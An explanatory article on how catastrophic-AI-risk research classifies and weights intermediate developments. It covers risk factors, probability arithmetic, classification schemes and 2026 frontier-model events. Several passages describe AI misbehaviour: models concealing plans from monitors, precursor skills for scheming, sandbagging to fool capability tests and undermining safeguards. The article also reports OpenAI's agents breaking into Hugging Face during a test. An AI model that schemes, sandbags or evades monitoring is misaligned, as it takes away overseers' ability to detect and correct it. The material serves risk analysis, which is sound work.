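# How analyses of catastrophic AI risk classify and weight intermediate developments

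## What is an intermediate development, and in what sense does it raise the risk?

In research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), an intermediate development is an AI-related event or change that is not itself a catastrophe but after which analysts judge a catastrophe more likely, or in some cases less likely. In one hypothetical case, a research group publishes a training method that lets anyone with a modest budget build a model as capable as the best on the market, at a hundredth of the usual cost. In another, the companies that run the most capable models can no longer follow what those models are doing, perhaps because the models stop writing out their reasoning in words that a person can read.

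Neither event hurts anybody by itself. Hospitals and small firms might be the main users of the cheap method, and defenders could adopt it as easily as attackers. A model that nobody can monitor may keep behaving well for years. An analyst might still raise her estimate of the risk of an eventual disaster on hearing of either event, but it is not obvious what she would mean. She could mean that the event starts a dangerous process, or only that she has learned something about how dangerous the situation already was.

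### What counts as the catastrophe

A development is intermediate only in relation to some final outcome, and analyses use different ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats existential risk as a subset. *The Precipice* (Toby Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Extinction would qualify, but so would other outcomes. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control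 of the world, and climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support.

The definition of the final outcome determines which events are intermediate. An AI-enabled attack that kills five million people is the final outcome for an analyst who uses the definition based on deaths. For an analyst concerned with permanent ruin, the same attack is an intermediate development that raises the risk, or possibly lowers it if it frightens governments into acting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accounts for this by splitting the probability of an existential outcome into two parts. The first is the probability of a specified civilisation-scale AI catastrophe multiplied by the probability that an existential outcome follows. The second is the probability of an existential outcome without any such catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. An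 analyst may omit the second part only by openly assuming that its probability is zero.

Even when the outcome is fixed, it can be unclear whether an event is an intermediate development or the catastrophe itself. Greaves considers a family of definitions on which an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the fraction but says 50% would also be reasonable. On these definitions, an event could be the catastrophe before anyone had suffered from it. For example, a loss of monitoring would count if it made a permanent AI takeover all but certain, but it would remain an intermediate development if it only raised the probability of a takeover from 5% to 10%.

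### Risk factors and Ord's way of measuring them

People use "risk" both for the probability of an unwanted event and for its cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) illustrates the second use with someone who calls insufficient testing of AI models "a significant risk". A more exact term for such a cause is "risk factor", a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe by causing or enabling it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) restates Ord's version, which covers any situation or event that may not be an existential risk in itself but can make an existential catastrophe more likely or reduce people's ability to respond to one. The cheap training method would make a catastrophe more likely by multiplying the number of people able to do serious harm, and the loss of monitoring would reduce people's ability to respond.

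In 80,000 Hours' 2020 podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord measures a factor by asking how much the total existential risk over the coming century, which he puts at one in six, would change if the factor were removed altogether. His example is war between great powers. He thinks that without any chance of such a war, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and about a tenth of the total risk would disappear. That tenth is a little under two percentage points. The same comparison can measure what Ord calls a security factor, a condition such as better education that would lower the total risk if there were more of it.

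This puts factors and direct risks in the same unit. Ord can therefore say that great-power war, which he treats only as a contributor, matters far more than asteroids. An asteroid could end humanity directly, but the risk of that is far below one percentage point. The contributions need not add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. If the cheap training method is dangerous mainly because nobody could monitor all the resulting copies, removing the method would eliminate much of the same risk as restoring the monitoring, and adding the two reductions together would count that risk twice.

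A factor's weight also depends on the size of the risks it acts on. Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at about one in a thousand. He guesses that its contribution as a risk factor is between 0.1% and 1%, mostly because it strains governments' capacity to deal with larger threats such as AI and engineered pandemics. He is more sceptical of scenarios that require two separate disasters to coincide. If each has a one in a hundred chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in ten thousand, so such a scenario adds much risk only if the disasters are strongly correlated. A loss of monitoring might produce such a correlation, because it would weaken the response to many different failures at once.

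Ord himself worries that, because almost anything bears on existential risk a little, people may use the idea of a risk factor to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a critical-reading exercise, accepts risk factors as a useful addition but objects that the book offers no clear way to combine its various criteria. It imagines one person who ranks AI first because its raw probability is highest and another who ranks nuclear war first because it may come sooner and also acts as a risk factor. The objection seems weaker against risk factors than against "soonness", since Ord's measure at least lets the two people compare the risks in the same units. But the measure still depends on numerical estimates, and Ord describes several of his own as very rough guesses.

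### Causes and signs

Pressing Ord's button makes a change in the world and lets the consequences follow. A forecaster who asks how worried she would be after learning of a development is instead asking what it would be evidence of, including whatever tends to accompany it. An indicator is an event that changes the estimated probability of catastrophe in this broader sense, whether or not it causes anything.

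In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says his estimate of the risk from extreme warming fell after he wrote *The Precipice*, for two reasons. Countries had moved away from the worst emissions path, which lowered the danger itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees to between 2.5 and 4 degrees. Ord calls this second change "evidential" and not causal, because people learned that the danger had been smaller all along.

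Greaves imagines a totalitarian dictatorship that takes over the world and, thanks to powerful AI, can never lose power. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping to overthrow it. If the public discovered the truth, the discovery would be very strong evidence of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would have happened when the dictators took over. To separate evidence of a catastrophe from its cause, Greaves distinguishes two operations on probabilities. *Conditioning* on an event means discarding every possible world in which it does not occur and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Conditioning on the discovery makes permanent dictatorship almost certain. *Counterfactual imaging* instead shifts the probability of each world without the event to the worlds that would have come about had the event occurred. Probability assigned to worlds in which the dictatorship could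 still fall shifts to worlds in which it could still fall but the public has found misleading evidence that it can't. The probability of permanent dictatorship stays the same because the discovery does not make the regime permanent.

She tentatively prefers imaging for this purpose. She also concedes that conditioning might do no practical harm in her example, since there is plausibly no way to make the bad discovery less likely without also making good news less likely. For AI developers, however, it could do harm. A company could make alarming discoveries rarer by no longer testing its models, and anyone who confused the discoveries with the danger could mistake that for progress.

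Both running examples can be causes of risk, signs of it, or a mixture. The cheap training method is a cause insofar as it gives capable models to people who will misuse them. It is a sign insofar as it shows that capable models were always easier to build than experts believed. In that case, other groups may be close to the same result, and keeping one paper from publication will achieve little. A switch from readable to unreadable reasoning is a cause because it removes a safeguard. If a study instead finds that the readable reasoning never matched what the models were doing, the safeguard was missing before the study. The estimate of risk should rise, but the study itself has probably made people safer, because they will stop relying on a check that does not work. Someone who wants to intervene should therefore try to prevent the switch but fund the study.

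One event can also give reasons for both more and less concern. Covid, as Ord describes it, exposed existing weaknesses in the world's defences against pandemics. It also acted as a warning shot, an alarming event that shows people a danger while they can still act, so it might have lowered later risk by prompting preparation. Ord found the response disappointing, with spending on defence against future pandemics weak in Britain and weaker still in the United States.

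### The arithmetic

Write U for the catastrophe and c for the intermediate development, both with a deadline and a clear criterion for whether they have happened. P(U) is the probability of the catastrophe, and P(U|c) is its probability given that c has happened. The probabilities must then satisfy

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + (1 − P(c)) × P(U|not c).

The overall estimate is the average of the estimates with and without the development, weighted by the probability of each case. The formula holds whether or not U and c are independent. The two-part split in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has the same form.

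Take an invented forecaster who gives the catastrophe a probability of 5% and the loss of monitoring a probability of 20%, and who says that the catastrophe would have a probability of 10% if monitoring were lost. In 1,000 possible futures she expects 50 catastrophes. Monitoring disappears in 200 futures, and 20 of those end in catastrophe. That leaves 30 catastrophes among the 800 futures in which monitoring survives, so P(U|not c) is 3.75%. The relative risk, P(U|c) divided by P(U), is 10% over 5%, or 2. (Medical researchers usually divide by P(U|not c) instead, which would give about 2.7 here, so figures from different fields need care.)

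These numbers don't show whether c is a cause. They are consistent with a world in which losing the ability to monitor makes catastrophes more likely, and there a guarantee of continued monitoring would reduce the number of catastrophes from 50 to 37 or 38. They are equally consistent with a world in which losing it has no effect. Suppose that in 250 of the 1,000 futures, advanced models have a hidden tendency to act against their operators, and that 50 of those 250 end in catastrophe. The other 750 futures are safe. Models with the tendency are more likely to drift into unreadable reasoning, so monitoring fails in 100 of the 250 dangerous futures and in 100 of the 750 safe ones, but the failure doesn't affect what happens next. Of the 200 futures without monitoring, 100 are dangerous and 20 end in catastrophe, which is again 10%. Of the 800 with monitoring, 150 are dangerous and 30 end in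 catastrophe, which is again 3.75%. In this world, a guarantee of continued monitoring would prevent none of the 50 catastrophes. An analyst needs an account of the mechanism to choose between the two worlds, because the conditional probabilities are the same in both.

The formula does require that if a development would raise the estimate, its failure to occur must lower it, because the current estimate is an average of the estimates with and without the development and cannot lie below both. The forecaster above must therefore drop from 5% to 3.75% if the deadline passes with monitoring intact and nothing else has changed. For a development with a probability of 1%, the drop is only about 0.05 percentage points, too small to notice. For a likely development the drop is large, and a forecaster contradicts herself if she would grow more worried if it happened but no less worried if it did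 not.

The relative risk has a ceiling for the same reason. Futures with both the development and the catastrophe are a subset of futures with the catastrophe, so P(c) × P(U|c) cannot exceed P(U), and the relative risk cannot exceed 1/P(c). With P(U) at 5%, the ceilings are as follows:

| Probability of the development, P(c) | Highest possible relative risk | Highest possible P(U\|c) |
|---|---|---|
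| 5% | 20 | 100% |
| 20% | 5 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 6.25% |

At the ceiling, catastrophe happens only if the development does. A forecaster who gives the loss of monitoring a 50% chance and says it would double a 5% risk therefore implies that there will be no catastrophe if monitoring survives. Few people who say "double" mean this. If the development is less likely than the catastrophe, the relative risk is instead limited to 1/P(U), which is 20 in this case, because P(U|c) cannot exceed 100%.

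A development that most people already expect thus cannot carry a large relative risk, because the overall estimate already includes most of its effect. It may still matter a great deal. Suppose the cheap capability gain has a probability of 80%, and the catastrophe has a probability of 6% with it and 1% without it. The overall estimate is again 5%, and the relative risk is only 1.2. If the gain is a cause, preventing it would remove four fifths of the risk, even though learning that it had happened would raise the estimate by just one percentage point.

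## How are intermediate developments classified?

Because conditional probabilities don't reveal mechanisms, analysts also describe intermediate developments by which dangers they contribute to, how the damage builds up, which abilities they make possible, or what precautions they warrant. At least five classification schemes exist, not counting the scales that grade losses of control and the maps that arrange technical milestones. The schemes can classify the same event very differently. None of the five was designed around the cheap training method or the loss of monitoring, so classifying these two examples takes some interpretation.

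### By causal role

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen classify the effects of AI by the larger dangers they worsen. They argue that AI can contribute to an existential catastrophe without reaching human-level general intelligence, because systems that already exist, or that developers have a clear path to building, can magnify known dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

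Their diagram starts with present and near-term AI and passes through five things that AI affects: relations between states, relations between states and corporations, relations between states and citizens, cybersecurity, and social media. It ends at six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters, unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), and stable repressive regimes. A separate box holds general risk factors, such as compromised political decision-making and diverted resources, which weaken the response to any danger.

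Relations between states have the most serious consequences in the diagram. Rivalry over AI can become an arms race in which developers cut corners on safety, so one link runs to unaligned AGI. Another runs to diverted resources, because governments focused on a race have less attention for other dangers. If the rivalry leads to a war between great powers, the states involved have reason to develop or use nuclear and biological weapons, which accounts for two more links. Cybersecurity leads only to relations between states, because AI may shift the balance between attack and defence and so raise international tension. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not count cybersecurity as a risk factor in its own right.

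AI affects social media through deliberate misuse, such as targeted disinformation, and through unintended effects, such as filter bubbles. Social media is linked in turn to political decision-making, since polarised legislatures struggle to pass laws, and to biological and environmental risk, since the outcome of a pandemic or of climate change depends partly on what the public believes and does. AI could also help someone engineer a pathogen, and training large models emits carbon. Corporate lobbying can distort political decisions, and AI surveillance makes a permanent repressive regime more feasible. Natural disasters have no direct link to AI, because it does not make events such as asteroid impacts more likely, though it could leave governments less able to respond to them.

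Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude from the pattern of links that AI's effect on relations between states deserves the most research, because it acts on five of the six sources of risk. The effect on relations between states and citizens acts on only one. They call such deductions "speculative at best". Counting links treats them all as equal, however much each one changes the total risk. Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, about a hundred times his figure for climate change. A link that raised the AI risk by a tenth would therefore add one percentage point to the total, while a link that doubled the climate risk would add a tenth of a point. The diagram also leaves out AI's benefits, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge but set aside.

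The cheap training method would strengthen the diagram's direct link from AI to biological risk, and it might intensify the race between states. The loss of monitoring has no obvious place in the diagram. The monitoring shown there is government surveillance of citizens, and improving it increases risk. A developer's ability to monitor its own models would affect the risk from unaligned AGI, but in the diagram only an arms race leads to that risk.

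### By the shape of the path

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh classifies risks by how the damage occurs. She calls a risk "decisive" if a superintelligent system could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that ends in extinction or permanent decline. An "accumulative" risk builds through many less severe disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

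The usual example of a decisive risk is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories, supply chains and power grids, and removes the humans who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh identifies three features of this path. The effects cascade quickly through all of civilisation, the system can reach all important infrastructure, and each gain in resources makes the next one easier while human checks fail to counteract this.

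On an accumulative path, the damage starts locally and compounds. AI systems connect to some critical infrastructure but not all of it, and the economy, politics and the media each respond to changes in the others. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2035, deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to tell real events from invented ones. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack infrastructure. People censor themselves because they are constantly watched, and they have lost trust in institutions. Complex financial products and automated trading have made markets fragile. A cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

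An invented example shows how this kind of wear can matter even when no single harm comes close to a catastrophe. Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 100, and the yearly chance of a shock larger than x is 1% × (100/x)². The yearly chance of collapse is then 1%. If manipulation and distrust reduce the society's limit to 50, the chance rises to 4%, and at a limit of 20 it rises to 25%, even though the shocks themselves have not changed. A harm that lowers the limit by 30 adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of collapse if the limit starts at 100, but 21 percentage points if it starts at 50. If accumulative risk works anything like this, a harm has no fixed weight, because its effect depends on how much resilience remains when it occurs.

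Kasirzadeh gives no such numbers and calls for computer simulations to supply them. Her scenario also does not isolate the effect of the earlier damage very well, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would severely harm even a healthy society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is evidence that damage spreads, but the objection was about whether the damage would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it encourages a fuller understanding of how AI affects society. This seems a good reason to study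 the interactions, but it doesn't help an analyst judge how close society is to its limit. Kasirzadeh lists the search for early warning signals among the open questions.

How the running examples are classified depends on what follows them. A sudden capability gain would be decisive if it led straight to an uncontrollable superintelligence, but it would contribute to the accumulative path if it gave thousands of criminals a slightly better tool. The loss of monitoring could remove the human checks that might have stopped a takeover, or it could be one of many slow losses of resilience. The speed of a development is therefore a poor guide to whether its path is decisive or accumulative.

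### By dimension

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* is more fine-grained and describes each risk by seven properties. The table gives Chin's ratings for three of the paper's six risks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Dimension | What it asks | CBRN | Gradual loss of control | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
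| Intent | Does anyone mean to do harm? | Intentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Competent | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Who acts, humans or AI? | Humans | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several interact? | Single-agent | Multi-agent | Variable |
| Linearity | Is the path a simple sequence, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear | Non-linear |
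| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | Internalised | Internalised | Externalised |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or an effect of an earlier effect? | First-order | First-order | Second-order |

The ratings are meant to suggest precautions, such as checking customers' identities when the risk is deliberate misuse, or mapping the interactions among several agents when the risk arises from those interactions.

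Chin also breaks each risk into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it, and a consequence. In the biological case, the hazard is an AI tool that can help design biological agents and has legitimate uses in medical research. A malicious person uses the tool to help design a dangerous agent, then produces and releases it. The release is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. Developers can intervene early by limiting what the tool can do, and governments can intervene late by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

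Chin compares this with the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store highly purified spores. The worry is that AI will let people with less knowledge and fewer resources do something similar. Chin cites studies on both sides of the dispute over how much language models already help.

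The cheap training method would act before this chain begins. More groups could build the hazardous tool, so a limit one careful developer placed on its own version would achieve less. The loss of monitoring would act between the hazard and the event. A company that can't follow what its model is doing will find it harder to notice that someone is using it to plan an attack. In Chin's terms, the company has lost a risk management measure. The scheme describes such measures as responses to a risk and has no category for the failure of a measure as a development in itself.

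The chain of hazard, event and consequence fits some risks better than others. Environmental harm accumulates continuously, so Chin finds no single event that triggers it. For geopolitical risk, Chin lists any event as a possible trigger, which gives an analyst little to watch for.

The ratings are also less firm than they appear in the table. Chin rates both the competency and the order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the discussion, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary. Rating a biological attack's reach as internalised also seems hard to justify, since most victims of a pandemic would have had nothing to do with the AI system or the attacker. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and assigns no probabilities. The cheap training method could share the profile of CBRN risk if terrorists used it, or of geopolitical risk if it set off a race,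 and an analyst can't tell from the scheme which possibility deserves more weight.

### By dependence between abilities

A precursory capability is a lesser ability that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes dividing each dangerous capability into such components and arranging them in zones that lead towards a "red line", a level of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the components "but for" skills, because the dangerous action is impossible without them.

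Pistillo and Stix sketched precursors for scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A simple chain of such precursors might begin with the ability to carry a plan through several steps, since a model that can't plan has nothing to hide. The model must next be able to recognise that people are observing it, because otherwise it would have no reason to hide anything. It must then be able to predict what the observers will notice. It could conceal a plan reliably over time only after developing these abilities.

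If a precursor skill is truly necessary for a dangerous ability, the probability of the ability without the skill is zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has an 80% chance of being able to plan, and that each later step (recognising observation, predicting what observers will notice, and reliable concealment) has a 50% chance once the previous one is in place. The chance of reliable concealment is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If tests show that the model can plan, the chance rises to 12.5%. It rises to 25% if the model also recognises observation, and to 50% if it can also predict what observers will notice. The first discovery multiplies the estimate by 1.25, the most that any development with an 80% probability can do, while each of the two later, less expected discoveries doubles it.

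These are probabilities that a model has the dangerous ability. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst would also have to estimate whether the model would use the ability and whether the safeguards would fail. The calculation also assumes that the tests work. If a model did badly on purpose (sandbagging), a tester would conclude that it lacked a skill it had. A skill is also not necessary if a model can reach the dangerous ability by another route. For example, a model with poor judgement about its observers might still escape notice if they couldn't read its reasoning.

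Tracking precursors is useful in practice because it gives people more time to act. Pistillo and Stix point out that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card, which reports its safety tests, until August. They recommend that developers tell government AI safety institutes about precursory capabilities as soon as internal tests reveal them, before deployment. The institutes would protect this information more strictly as a model moved closer to a red line.

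This scheme handles the loss of monitoring better than it handles the cheap training method. If monitoring fails because models have learned to conceal their plans, the failure is a late step on the path to scheming. If it fails because the developer adopted a design that produces no readable reasoning, the scheme would not count it. The cheap method reproduces existing abilities at a lower price, so it changes the number of developers in each zone without moving any model along the scale. Pistillo noted this trend in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model that rivalled leading American ones for about $5.6 million.

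### By the action required

Developers have classified capabilities by what they will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before deployment. One that reaches Critical needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

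| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
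| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A capability threshold gives a development a weight but not a probability of catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, ranks Critical capability above High and attaches consequences to each, but does not state how likely a catastrophe is above or below the threshold. Pistillo describes such policies as using capability levels as a proxy for risk.

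An observer can sometimes infer part of the missing number. If halting development costs C and the harm it might prevent would cost L, a simple calculation makes a halt worthwhile when it lowers the probability of that harm by more than C/L. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A developer that accepted a $2 billion loss to avoid a $200 billion disaster would be implying that the halt lowered its probability by at least one percentage point. This inference holds only if the developer weighs costs this way, and a company under commercial pressure may instead set the threshold wherever it expects to be able to comply.

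The same label can also cover very different risks. OpenAI says a Critical biological capability could lead to millions of deaths, while its definition of severe harm begins at thousands. A model's weight in a risk analysis also depends on who can use it, which a capability test does not measure.

Pistillo reports complaints that terms such as "meaningfully improved assistance" are open to several readings and that outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some researchers want the policies to include causal pathways and probabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their legal duties. According to Pistillo, its second draft asked developers to identify the pathways to each systemic risk and to give best-effort estimates of timelines, for example as probability distributions over scenarios. Chin lists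 the four systemic risks named in the code as CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Neither running example has a threshold of its own at OpenAI. If the cheap method came from automated research inside the company, it could reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement, but if a university group published it, no OpenAI model would have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a broader definition of cyber offence risk that includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which describes the danger of the cheap method well.

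The Preparedness Framework lists sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not track with thresholds. If a model has a High or Critical capability and also tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still hold. The framework also warns that a model able to carry out long attacks on its own and evade monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. A loss of monitoring would therefore make every other threshold more dangerous to cross, which is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor.

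### What happened when a model reached Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

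OpenAI had started to respond before the confirmation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI therefore took compute-intensive precautions against a capability that was only a possibility, although it never said how probable it thought the capability was.

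The threshold was only part of the reason for this. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a security test, and the company cited that incident together with the evidence about Astra as its reasons for acting. Outsiders cannot tell what either would have led to alone.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September despite its Critical rating, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This is compatible with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides what is adequate. In November it gave the same rating to a more specialised model. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux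 kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Only a small group of vetted customers received access.

By then OpenAI had also made monitoring part of its decision to proceed with a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before its release. During training and before deployment, the company evaluates monitorability, meaning how reliably an observer can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards required more time. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a news report in Ukrainian, describes OpenAI's proposal that all leading developers should prove their safeguards adequate before passing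 each new capability threshold. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor the model well enough, so a loss of monitoring would itself be a reason to stop.

A threshold can also lose weight while its definition stays the same. Pistillo describes the original commitment behind these policies as stalling further scaling and deployment if protective measures fell short. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the first such policy in 2023. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's response to a dangerous capability therefore now depends partly on its competitors' progress.

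| Scheme | Cheap capability gain | Loss of monitoring | What the scheme misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Strengthens the link to biological risk and may intensify the race between states | No clear place | The strength of each link, AI's benefits, and the failure of developers' own safeguards |
| Shape of the path | Decisive or accumulative, depending on what follows | Removes a check on a takeover, or wears down resilience | How much resilience remains, and where a single event belongs before its path is known |
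| Dimension | Makes the hazard more common | Removes a measure between hazard and event | Probabilities, and failed safeguards as developments in their own right |
| Dependence between abilities | No movement, but more developers in each zone | A late step towards scheming if the model causes it | Cost, access and motive, and alternative routes to the same ability |
| Action required | Counts if it takes the developer's own model over a threshold | Raises the standard that safeguards must meet | The probability of harm, advances made elsewhere, and slow damage to society |

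## How could a sudden, cheap gain in capability lead towards catastrophe?

A gain in capability is sudden if defenders have little time to prepare before people start using it, and cheap if it puts the ability within reach of many more people. A gain can be sudden without being cheap, or cheap without being sudden. If the company with the world's largest computing budget unexpectedly built a model that could break into most power grids, the gain would be sudden, but only that company would have it. If the model's price then fell steadily over ten years, thousands of people could end up able to afford it, but defenders would have plenty of time to prepare.

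Some recent releases have come close to combining the two. In July 2026, OpenAI offered a model called GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares them on 23 benchmarks, or standard tests. Luna scored higher on only 9, but these included 7 of the 10 that tested professional work or long, multi-step tasks. It was much worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41.3% where GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

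*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of making AI training more efficient. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the level of performance that a given budget can buy. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data. Because the same improvement produces both effects, the developers with the most computing power tend to reach a dangerous ability first, and others reach it later as the cost falls. Governments and companies can use the time in between to prepare.

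How often gains are sudden is debatable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. But as Pilz and colleagues point out, a particular ability can appear abruptly even when a model's measured performance improves continuously. Steady progress can also be too fast for a slow defender. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, an institution that takes a year to respond would face models that can handle tasks about three to eight times as long as when it began.

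*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls this timing problem the capability-control gap and writes it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed measure, so the paper uses the gap between them as conceptual shorthand and warns against reading it as a probability. A widening gap would not prove that catastrophe was coming, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, and the gap may already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

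The paper also compares the time between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to respond to them, both of which an analyst can at least measure in months. Suppose defenders need nine months to protect most targets after a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model. If attackers get the ability after twelve months, the defenders finish three months early. But if a cheap training method gives attackers the ability after two months, the targets are exposed for seven months, even though the best model is no more capable and the defenders are no slower.

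A sudden, cheap gain in capability could lead towards catastrophe by letting more people misuse that capability, making rules based on computing power ineffective, pushing rivals to cut safety work to keep up, or speeding up AI research.

### More people able to misuse it

Suppose the number of would-be attackers with a budget of at least b is proportional to 1/b. If 10 of them can afford an attack that costs $100,000, then 100 can afford one that costs $10,000. A tenfold fall in price always produces ten times as many able attackers under this rule, but other distributions of budgets give very different answers:

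| Number with a budget of at least b | Able at $100,000 | Able at $10,000 | Able at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/√b | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Proportional to 1/b | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to 1/b² | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Log-normal: 440 people, median budget $1,000, standard deviation a factor of ten | 10 | 70 | 220 |

In the log-normal case, the first tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of people able to attack by seven, but the next multiplies it by only about three, because fewer would-be attackers are left to add. To choose between the rows, an analyst would need data on the finances of people who want to cause mass harm, and such data are bound to be poor.

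The price must also cover the whole attack. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with $10,000 spent on AI and $90,000 on equipment and materials. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only to $91,000, and the 1/b rule gives about 10% more able attackers, not ten times as many. Cheap AI therefore matters most when it replaces the expensive part of an attack. It may do so in hacking, where much of the cost is skilled labour. It would help less if the attacker still needed the sort of laboratory behind the 2001 anthrax letters.

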